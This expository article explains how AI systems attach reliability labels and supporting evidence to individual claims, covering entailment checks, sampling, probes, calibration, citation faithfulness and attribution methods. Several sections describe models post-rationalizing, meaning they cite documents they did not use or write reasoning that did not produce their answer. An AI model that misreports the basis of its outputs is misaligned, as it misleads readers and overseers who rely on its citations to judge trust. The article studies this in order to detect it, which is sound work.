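# Evidence for Reliability Labels on AI Claims, and Whether It Reflects the Model's Reasoning

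## What reliability labels are and what can count as their evidence

A reliability label is a mark that an AI system attaches to a single statement in an answer to show how far a reader can rely on it. The mark may be a word or phrase ("supported", "contradicted", "low confidence"), a percentage or a coloured underline. It often comes with something meant as evidence, such as a passage from a web page, a set of alternative answers or a written reason. Developers build these labels because large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, mix true and false statements in equally fluent prose, and a general warning that the system makes mistakes does not help readers decide which sentences to check.

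The following answer is invented, and so is the lighthouse. Someone asks an assistant about Harrow Point and gets three sentences back: "The Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. Thomas Vane designed it. The tower is 40 metres tall." The system then displays this:

| Claim | Label | Shown as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871 | supported | A county history page: "The Harrow Point light first shone in 1871" |
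| Thomas Vane designed it | uncertain | Ten fresh answers to the same question: four name Vane, three name Robert Ashe, three name nobody |
| The tower is 40 metres tall | contradicted | A coastguard register: "Harrow Point, white tower, 31 m" |

Each row holds one claim, a checkable statement within the answer. The answering model is the model that wrote the three sentences. The labeler is whatever assigned the labels, which may be the answering model itself, a second model, or a formula applied to the answering model's probabilities.

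A single sentence in an answer can contain several claims. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) splits a sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández into five: his nationality, profession, position, club and the club's league. Any of these could be wrong while the others are right. Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone specifies who "he" is and what time is meant. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with an example about George Harrison and his first solo album. In many systems, a language model splits the sentences and fills in the missing context, so it can introduce errors before any claim is labeled.

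### Labels from documents

The labels "supported" and "contradicted" in the lighthouse answer come from comparing a claim with a document. The usual tool is an entailment classifier, a model that takes two texts and predicts whether the first gives good reason to believe the second, rules it out, or does neither. Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. The classifier should return "entailment" for the county page and the claim about 1871, and "contradiction" for the coastguard register and the claim about 40 metres. It would return "neutral" for a page about the lighthouse's paintwork, and designers differ on what to show the reader in that case.

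People can make the same comparison. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the claim. Their test allows some inference. For example, a passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although it never states his age.

The documents often come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection for texts relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt (the text the model receives as input) before the model writes. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve before writing, 18% write first and then look for sources, 20% use documents the user supplies,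 and 4% search while writing. Schreieder and colleagues point out that plain RAG produces no citations by itself, so a designer has to add them.

### Labels from the model's uncertainty

The "uncertain" label on Thomas Vane did not require a document. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups methods for estimating a model's uncertainty by whether they use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the confidence the model states when asked.

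A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. To show readers how uncertain a word was, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from one. If a word's three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average would be about 0.71, and the reader would see an uncertainty of 29%. The only evidence for such a label is the number itself and perhaps the tokens the model didn't choose. The uncertainty can also be high because several wordings would fit. One person whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a low probability may reflect only a choice between "footballer" and "football player".

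Repeated sampling avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The system asks the model the same question several times and counts how many answers agree with the claim. In RELIC, one model turns each claim into a question ("What is Rodrigo's nationality?"), a second extracts the answer from every sample, and an entailment classifier groups the answers that mean the same thing. The counts determine the label, and the groups are its evidence, because the reader can open the sentences that agree with the claim and those that contradict it. Vane's four votes against Ashe's three are evidence of this kind. Unlike the county page, these votes all come from the answering model, so they measure its consistency. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times will therefore look perfectly reliable.

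Verbal confidence is the simplest to obtain. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, had models answer a question and then, in a second prompt, asked for the probability that the answer was correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. A number alone provides no evidence, but a model can also write a reason for it. The reason is often a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final output. In the lighthouse example, the model might write that harbour boards usually employed their own engineer and that Vane held that post around 1870, so the probability is 0.6. These steps read as a justification, but they may not have influenced the 0.6. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models relied heavily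 on their written steps in some tasks and merely produced them after the fact in others.

Xia and colleagues looked for a different kind of evidence in the training texts that influence a model's stated confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence number. They estimated which set had more influence by measuring how similar the adjustment each text would make to the model in training was to the adjustment the confidence statement would make. They reported the result as a ratio, which is above 1 when the texts on the subject had more influence in more of the comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 scored 1.42 over five sets of questions. The 13-billion version scored 0.78, which suggests that general texts about confidence influenced its confidence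 numbers more than texts related to the question did. Xia and colleagues use the ratio only for whole models because single influence estimates are noisy, so the method does not support a product that displays one "influential" training text beside one claim.

### Labels from probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training a probe requires labeled examples, and for long answers the labels usually come from another labeler.

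Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates and citations in other models' answers as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted the last two as fabrications and trained probes to predict the result while the text was still being written. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported item, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples vary in meaning, reached 0.71. The training labels were imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in passages with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.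 A probe trained on these labels therefore predicts Claude's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

Such a system has no passage or rival answers to show as evidence. It could show only the internal features that affected the score, and it is hard to say what those features represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it, and that the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property of interest.

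Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this is largely what happens, and that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling a learned association, true or not. Barack Obama's name, for example, often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can lead a model to a true statement about him, or just as easily to the false "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". On a LLaMA model, detection methods separated false statements of this kind from true ones with an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with no such association behind them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) traces the signal to the flow of information from question to answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and to patterns in the model's own answer text when it doesn't. An "internal feature" behind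 the label on Thomas Vane could thus mean that the model recalled something about the lighthouse, or that the sentence resembles those it writes when it has nothing to recall, and a reader has no way to check either possibility.

### Truth, support and certainty

Labels that look alike can describe whether a claim is true, whether a given source supports it, or how certain the model is. Suppose the lighthouse in the earlier claim about 1871 opened in 1874, the county page misprints the date as 1871, and only four of ten fresh answers give 1871. The correct labels for the claim would then be "false" for truth, "supported" for support by the county page, and "uncertain" for the model's certainty.

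Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test. They take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate assessment, because factual accuracy depends on both the source's quality and whether it supports the claim. This separation is sensible for research but riskier in a product, where a reader who sees a green "supported" label has little reason to suspect an error in the source itself, such as a misprint in a county history.

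The measure for certainty is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a system marks ten claims "80% confident" and eight are correct, it is calibrated on those ten. If only five are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Developers can correct some of this afterwards by using past cases to adjust the displayed confidence, for example by showing this system's "80%" as "50%". But calibration describes groups of claims, so a system can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers decide which claims to check. This happens when it puts 50% on every claim and half of all its claims are correct.

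The meaning of a reliability label also depends on what counts as correct. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model writes an answer, another splits it into claims of at most 15 words, and a verifier checks each claim, in some versions with a web search. The system turns the verdicts into scores between 0 and 1, then rescales them to match the rate at which evidence supports the claims. Even if the system were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.8 would mean that evidence supports about eight in ten such claims. That rate is the same as the share of claims that are true only if the evidence is sound.

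### The labeler and the answering model

In that pipeline, the labeler is separate from the answering model. Experiments so far have found little loss of accuracy from this separation, although the answering model could have inside information about how it reached its answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after training for the task, was better than Llama3-70B itself at predicting whether Llama3-70B had answered correctly.

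In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained two probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, one on that model's activations and the other on the activations of a different model reading the same question. Over full test sets, the two probes did about equally well in most comparisons. The researchers suspected a confound because the models got the same factual questions right or wrong about 80% of the time, so almost any model's activations would indicate which questions were hard. When they scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the probe trained on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematics. The three models in the main comparison were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same overall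 trends.

An accurate label is weak evidence that the labeler had access to anything private to the answering model, because most of what predicts an error seems to be visible in the question and the text of the answer. This makes it easier to build a labeler for a model whose activations are unavailable. It also means that the evidence for a label can be an accurate account of why the labeler chose "uncertain" without showing how the answering model arrived at the name Vane.

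### Support and contribution

The same gap can arise when the evidence is a passage. Suppose the assistant answered the lighthouse question with no documents in its prompt, producing "1871" from what it had learned in training. The labeler then searched the web, found the county page, ran the entailment classifier and printed "supported". Without the page, the assistant would have made the same claim, but the labeler would not have printed "supported". The page supports the claim, which is a relation between two texts, but it helped cause only the label.

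RAG lets a retrieved document contribute to an answer but doesn't guarantee that it does. With the county page in the prompt, the model might read the year off the page, or it might produce the year from memory and then cite the page because it happens to match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital already knows "Berlin" from training and may cite a document that names Berlin as the capital. The result is indistinguishable from an answer drawn from that document. The model may also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife simply because the word "Berlin" occurs there, in which case the citation is wrong as well. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share of citations that do not reflect what the model used at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.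 What makes a citation faithful needs a separate definition.

A source can also contribute to a claim without supporting it. The model may have taken the 40-metre figure for the tower from a retrieved page about another lighthouse. In that case, the page caused the error, but the system shows the coastguard register because the register justifies the label "contradicted". The register is enough for a reader to decide whether to believe the claim, but it doesn't show an engineer why the model made the mistake.

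Some tools display documents beside an answer without establishing that the documents support it or that they influenced what the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built one such tool, OLMoTrace, for the OLMo models. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data and, within about five seconds, highlights the parts of an answer that appear there word for word and shows the documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the model's words, and that the document should not be taken as supporting evidence for them, even though the display looks much like a set of citations.

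## What it takes for evidence to be the reason for a label

When a system labels a claim "supported" and shows a passage, a reader may take the passage as the reason the system made the claim, the reason it chose the label, or both. The evidence is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person.

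An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Suppose developers train a program on explanations that people wrote, then use it to explain each of a model's decisions. The training rewards text that resembles human explanations, whether or not the model decided that way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation's accuracy has legal consequences.

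They also hold that people can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations. A rater would have to know how the model reached its output, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. The rater can only compare the explanation with how a person would have reasoned, which measures plausibility. An answer key written by experts has the same flaw, because it describes what the model should have done, while an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. A historian could confirm that the county page supports the 1871 opening date of the Harrow Point lighthouse, but reading the page wouldn't show whether the assistant used it.

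Evidence can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered to the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find highlighted content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right answers and perform better. The highlights would still be a false account of how the model decided. Evidence for a reliability label could likewise help people sort good claims from bad ones while having nothing to do with the reasons for the label.

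Researchers have to test faithfulness by intervening on the model or its input. Many of these tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, so that removing one part shows how much it mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing it, and it fails when two passages contain the same fact. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. Asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input is more useful.

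### The conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues apply this idea to citations in retrieval-augmented generation. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the system retrieved and gave to the model.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document causally affected the claim.

The conditions separate the possible cases in their Berlin example, where document 1 names the capital and document 2 is about nightlife:

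| How the model gets to its answer and citation | Cited | Supports the claim? | Affected the claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes "Berlin" from document 1 | Document 1 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| It recalls "Berlin" from training, then finds a document that agrees | Document 1 | Yes | No | Correct but post-rationalized |
| It recalls "Berlin" from training, then finds a document containing the word | Document 2 | No | No | Wrong and post-rationalized |

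A reader who opens document 2 will notice the wrong citation, but neither a careful reader nor an entailment classifier can tell the two citations of document 1 apart.

The support condition makes this definition narrower than the everyday sense of "faithful". A retrieved note that states only that Bonn is no longer the capital might steer a model towards "Berlin". Citing the note would correctly identify an influence on the answer but would not meet the definition, because the note doesn't state that Berlin is the capital. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) builds on the same definition but describes faithfulness only as a genuine causal influence of the document on the statement, a description the Bonn note would meet.

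Wallat and colleagues concede that their causal condition is abstract, and they derive two more concrete requirements from it. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same statement from another source, such as a different document or its memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

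The requirement about altered information is hard to test. Suppose a researcher changes document 1 to "The capital of Germany is Bonn". If the model now answers "Bonn", it has followed the document. If it still answers "Berlin", it may have relied on document 1 before and now be answering from memory, which the requirement allows, or it may never have used document 1 at all. Telling which happened would require observing the model's internal process, and Wallat and colleagues judged the available techniques insufficient for that.

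Wallat and colleagues based their experiment on the requirement about irrelevant documents because testing it needs only inputs and outputs. They inserted short phrases from the model's answers into documents that didn't support those answers. A model that fails this test has probably cited unfaithfully, assuming, as they acknowledge, that the insertion didn't change how the model arrived at its answer. Passing is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that always answers from memory and then cites the best-matching document could keep the same citation when someone adds an irrelevant one.

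### Evidence found after the answer

Some systems have the model write its answer first and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations "unfaithful to the model by design". Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A citation is faithful to the answering model only if the cited document affected the claim.
2. A document can affect a claim only if its content reaches the model before the model finishes writing the claim.
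3. In these systems, the search for a document to cite begins after the model has finished writing, and the claim does not change afterwards.
4. The cited document therefore did not affect the claim, and the citation is unfaithful.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Although the search happens after the model makes the claim, the model may have already learned from the document in training. If the county page was in the assistant's training data, it could be the source of "1871". Wallat and colleagues exclude this case by definition, since they count only documents that the model received as context. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, use a definition that would include it. They call a training source "contributive" according to how much the model would differ if developers had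 trained it without that source. Under this definition, a search after the fact could find a page that did contribute, but only by luck, because the search selects pages for agreement with the claim, not for their role in training.

A citation can also be correct by luck when the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citations, and a second search then supplies them. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design as well, but the second search may return a page that the model had already read and used. "By design" is therefore best understood as a criticism of the procedure, which does nothing to match the documents it displays to those that influenced the answer. It doesn't imply that every citation misreports the source. If a system revises the claim after reading what the search found, the argument's third step is false and the argument doesn't apply.

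In the lighthouse example, the labeler read the county page before it printed "supported", so the page can faithfully explain the labeler's verdict even if it doesn't faithfully explain the assistant's claim.

Finding the evidence before choosing the label doesn't guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the label. If the labeler is a language model, it may have learned the lighthouse's opening date in training and print "supported" whatever the page contains. The page would then be a post-rationalization of the label. To check, a tester could change the year on the page to 1884 and run the labeler again. If it still prints "supported", the label did not depend on the year on the page, and a reader who takes the page as the reason for the label is mistaken.

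A stricter standard would require the evidence to be enough, by itself, to determine the label. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) works with explanations of this kind for boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each explanation is a set of input features, none of them redundant, that guarantees the same class whatever values the other features take. It does not guarantee the confidence. In these models, a total of zero or more gives the positive class, and a formula converts the total into a confidence. A total of 5 gives about 99% and a total of 0.1 gives about 52%, so one explanation can cover predictions with very different confidence.

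Chagas and colleagues therefore require every case covered by the explanation to reach a minimum confidence, and found that this made the explanations only modestly longer. The same gap could arise with labels on claims, where a passage might fully account for "supported" but not for "supported, 95% confident". Their guarantees rely on translating every path through the trees into a logical formula, which would be far harder with a large language model.

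### Duplicate causes

Applying the causal condition means deciding whether a document affected a claim. The obvious test is to remove the document and see what changes. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known version of this idea, that a cause makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the idea to score a retrieved document as the probability of the claim with the document present minus its probability with the document removed.

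Suppose that passages A and B both give the year the lighthouse opened, and that the probability of the model writing "1871" depends on them as follows:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.92 |

Removing passage A lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, so A scores 0.02, and B scores the same. Removing both lowers it to 0.10. Someone who tested the passages one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the claim depends almost entirely on having at least one of them.

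Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller writes about components inside neural networks and recommends removing them in groups, as well as activating them where they are normally inactive. The counterpart of activating a component would be adding passage A to a prompt that contains neither passage, which raises the probability by 0.80.

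A related problem is preemption, in which one cause acts and thereby keeps another from acting. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire after seeing the other shoot. Only the assassin who fired caused the death, but the dictator would have died without that assassin too. Lewis dealt with such cases by tracing the chain of events from the shot to the death, since only one gun fired a bullet. Similarly, the model might take the year from A and not use B, or it might combine the two. The four probabilities in the table fit both possibilities, so telling them apart requires tracing the steps inside the model.

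#### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, gives a different answer from removal. It averages what each passage adds over every order in which someone could put the passages into the prompt. If A goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80, and B then adds 0.02. If B goes in first, the gains are reversed. Each passage therefore gets (0.80 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.41. For n passages, the general formula for passage i is:

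φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other passages, |S| is the number of passages in S, and v(S) is the probability of the claim when the prompt contains only S. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the properties that make the method attractive for documents: the values add up to the total effect (0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82), documents that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a document that never adds anything gets zero.

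The 0.02 means that the model would almost certainly still make the claim if one of the pages were removed. The 0.41 is each page's share of the increase that the two pages produce together. Neither number is the probability that the model relied on A when it had both pages. Even if the model always took the year from A when both were present, B would still get 0.41, because B would have produced nearly the same increase on its own. A page's Shapley value also depends on what else is in the prompt. A would get 0.80 if it were the only page, but about 0.27 if a third page contained the same fact and the total effect stayed at 0.82, even though A's text and its effect on its own would be unchanged.

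Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers another way to grade overlapping causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of an election won 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the outcome, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For the passages, removing B alone makes A decisive, so A's responsibility is 1/2.

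Chockler and Halpern define "blame" as the responsibility an observer should expect something to have, given their uncertainty. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown marksman has a live bullet, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, someone who knows that the model took the year from either A or B, but has no idea which, would assign each a blame of 1/2.

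The right measure depends on its purpose. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points out that if owners of training data were paid based on single removal, two owners with nearly identical data could both receive nothing. Shapley values avoid this, but the number of combinations needed to compute them exactly grows quickly, from 32 for five passages to more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that one shortcut, treating documents as independent, is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

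*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed for Shapley values by scoring once how well each source supports the key points of an answer, then calculating the values from those scores. The values divide credit by how well each source supports the answer, which may be a reasonable way to pay publishers. They don't show which sources the model used, because the method doesn't rerun the answering model with sources removed.

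#### How often duplicates occur

Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination among the components of large language models. Several causes usually add up in these models, and removing any one has a visible effect. Facts, however, are often repeated across passages. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 154 questions about long documents such as reports and financial filings. For 19.5% of the questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the benchmark had marked as evidence. A language model annotated the documents, and a human review suggested that it had missed some copies and that the true share was nearer a third.

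Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked evidence in documents that contained copies of it and asked four models the questions again. Between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When the researchers covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, the evidence looked unnecessary when the researchers covered only the marked passage, but the answer became wrong when they covered all the copies. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers had selected them to contain copies. Yuan and colleagues stress that even covering every copy shows only that the answer depends on the fact. If the fact appears in two places, covering either or both can't show which one the model read.

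#### Memory as a duplicate

The model's memory can act as another copy of the fact. Suppose a model writes "Berlin" with probability 0.97 when it has no documents and 0.99 when it has document 1. Removing the document changes the probability by 0.02, just as removing A did. Removing every other document won't help, because the remaining copy is in the model's weights. The Shapley value doesn't help either. A single document can be added in only one order, so document 1 gets 0.02, and memory gets no share because it is there before any document is added.

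To assign memory a share of the credit for the answer, a researcher would need to know how the same model would answer if it had document 1 but had never learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Deleting a passage from a prompt is easy, but there is no clean way to delete one fact from a model. Worledge and colleagues' comparison with a model trained without a given source wouldn't isolate the effect of memory, because countless other training texts contain the same fact. Changing the document to name Bonn would show which source the model follows when the document and memory disagree, but not which one it uses when they agree. So for well-known facts, if removing the document has little effect on the answer, the citation could be either faithful or post-rationalized.

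### Whether support is enough

Faithfulness is hard to establish, but readers don't need it to check a claim. Someone who wants to know when the lighthouse opened can read the county page and consider how reliable a county history is. How the assistant arrived at 1871 doesn't change what the page contains. Worledge and colleagues call sources that back up a claim "corroborative" and point out that such sources would serve equally well if a different model had produced the same sentence. In the Berlin example, document 1 is equally good evidence whether the model used it or not.

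Faithfulness without support can be useless to this reader. Some systems shorten retrieved documents before passing them to the answering model, which may then cite the shortened text. The citation can accurately record what the model read and still give the reader nothing reliable to check. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured support in such systems, not causal faithfulness. In one setting, citations scored 0.86 for precision against machine-written summaries but 0.12 against passages from the original sources. Methods that trace influential training data can have a similar problem. Worledge and colleagues note that these methods sometimes flag texts irrelevant to the subject of the answer.

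Even when the displayed passage supports a claim, a reader who sees only that passage can't tell whether other retrieved pages contradict the claim. Suppose the system retrieves five pages, and two date the lighthouse to 1871 while three date it to 1874. A model that recalls 1871 and then looks for agreement will cite one of the two, and the label "supported" will be correct for that page. The reader needs to see the three pages that disagree, and proof that the cited page influenced the model would not reveal them.

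The case for faithfulness is stronger when people judge the system instead of a single claim. Wallat and colleagues want users to be able to assess an answer by the credibility of its sources. They argue that simple fact-checking may be inadequate in law and medicine, where the documents are complex. A lawyer who can't check every passage may infer from the citations that the answers come from the statutes. That inference is wrong if the model generated the answers from memory, even if every citation is correct.

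The difference matters when the documents change. Suppose a hospital replaces an old dosage guideline with a new one in the documents its assistant searches. If the assistant has been taking doses from the guideline, its answers should follow the new version. If it has been recalling doses from training and citing the guideline because the numbers matched, it may go on giving the old dose, and months of correct citations would not have warned the staff. *The Deterministic Horizon* bases its test on this concern. An assistant that cites a paragraph for a regulatory decision passes only if removing the paragraph would change the decision. Duplicates of the paragraph complicate the test, but it addresses whether the assistant's answers depend on the text it cites, which the hospital needs to know.

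Developers repairing a system also need more than support, because a source that exposes an error, like the coastguard register, doesn't show where the error came from. Worledge and colleagues give legal drafting as a task that needs both kinds of evidence: sources that show whether a document follows local law, and a record of the training texts the model's concepts came from. Someone deciding whether to trust a labeler on the next thousand claims mainly needs to know whether its evidence is faithful to the labeler, and has much less need to know how the answering model produced those claims.

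Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would make the origin of the claim clearer if the model could report it accurately. But omitting the citation would deprive readers who only want to check the claim of a useful page. A system could instead keep the page and describe it as "found after the answer was written". This description is accurate whenever the search followed the answer, and it requires no knowledge of what happened inside the model.

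## How supporting passages are found, and how often they support the claim

To label claims against documents, a system splits an answer into claims, restores their missing context, retrieves passages, judges whether they support each claim, combines the judgments into a label and selects the text to show. Two systems from Microsoft Research together cover these steps. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which extracts the claims, and *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system that checks them.

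### Splitting the answer and restoring context

Claimify processes an answer sentence by sentence, using a language model at three stages. The selection stage removes unverifiable content, such as the word "iconic" in a sentence about the American flag. The disambiguation stage checks whether the question or nearby sentences make the intended meaning of any ambiguous wording clear. If they don't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is unambiguous. The decomposition stage splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

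Splitting an answer into claims can add claims the answer didn't make or omit ones it did. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Using a language model as the judge, they found that the original text implied 99.0% of Claimify's claims but only 89.1% of the weakest method's. Omissions were more common. Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable pieces of information, and VeriScore, a more cautious method, captured 56.1%. Omitted claims get no label, so readers can easily assume there is nothing wrong with them.

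The typical context error is leaving out a detail that changes the verdict. Suppose an answer describes John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search finds Smith opposing healthcare regulation, the system will reject a claim that was accurate in the original answer. To measure the problem, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence for both versions. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method. Some of those differences may be due to chance in the search results.

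For another 8% to 10% of claims, both versions were labeled supported, but the evidence for the shorter one didn't support the fuller one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence describing Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim says only that Miller "has been described as an architect", the search may return a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The label "supported" would be correct, but the passage shown with it would be about the wrong man.

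### Retrieving and judging passages

VeriTrail checks claims in text that a model produces in several steps, such as a book summary built from summaries of shorter sections. It starts with the texts used in the last step and works back towards the book. In each round, a program numbers the sentences, and a language model returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence and looks up the rest, so VeriTrail can't quote an invented sentence. The model then labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".

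Retrieval usually fails by missing evidence. If the model selects no sentences, VeriTrail labels the claim "not fully supported", so a claim whose evidence it overlooked gets the same label as a fabricated one. Metropolitansky and Larson tested the system on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. When VeriTrail stopped at the first unfavourable verdict, only 44.1% of its "not fully supported" labels were correct. When it stopped only after three such verdicts in a row, that figure rose to 75.6%, but the share of unsupported claims it caught fell from 86.5% to 70.8%.

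Judges often miss details. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that models overlooked numbers and contextual cues. In one of its examples, a search engine put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and cited a page that gave 3.81%. The country, year and subject all match, so a judge that mainly checks the topic will accept the citation.

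A judge also needs enough surrounding text. "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" supports a claim about John Smith only if an earlier sentence names him and the company. VeriTrail therefore gives the judge the whole passage when the evidence comes from the original source, and a summary of the evidence when it comes from an intermediate text.

### Combining the judgments and choosing what to show

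Some claims need several passages to support them. Suppose a claim mentions two acquisitions that a company made in 2020 to expand into healthcare. One passage reports the first acquisition, another reports the second, and a third describes the healthcare strategy. A system that judges each passage separately will reject the claim, although the three together support it. VeriTrail avoids this by judging the selected evidence together.

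Combining labels across a whole answer can hide an error. *FActScore*, a method described below, scores an answer by the share of its claims that a source supports. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) tests it on a biography of "Dick Hanley" that mixes facts about an American football figure with facts about a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography scores 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed.

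The text shown to the reader may also differ from what the judge read. VeriTrail shows the selected sentences, but the judge bases its verdict on the full passage or the summary. A reader who sees only "He served as its CEO" has less evidence than the judge had, and the verdict may have depended on something else in the passage.

### Label scales

The simplest scale has two values, attributable or not. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) counts an answer as attributable to a passage if most human raters agree that it is, and also uses an entailment classifier to make this judgment automatically.

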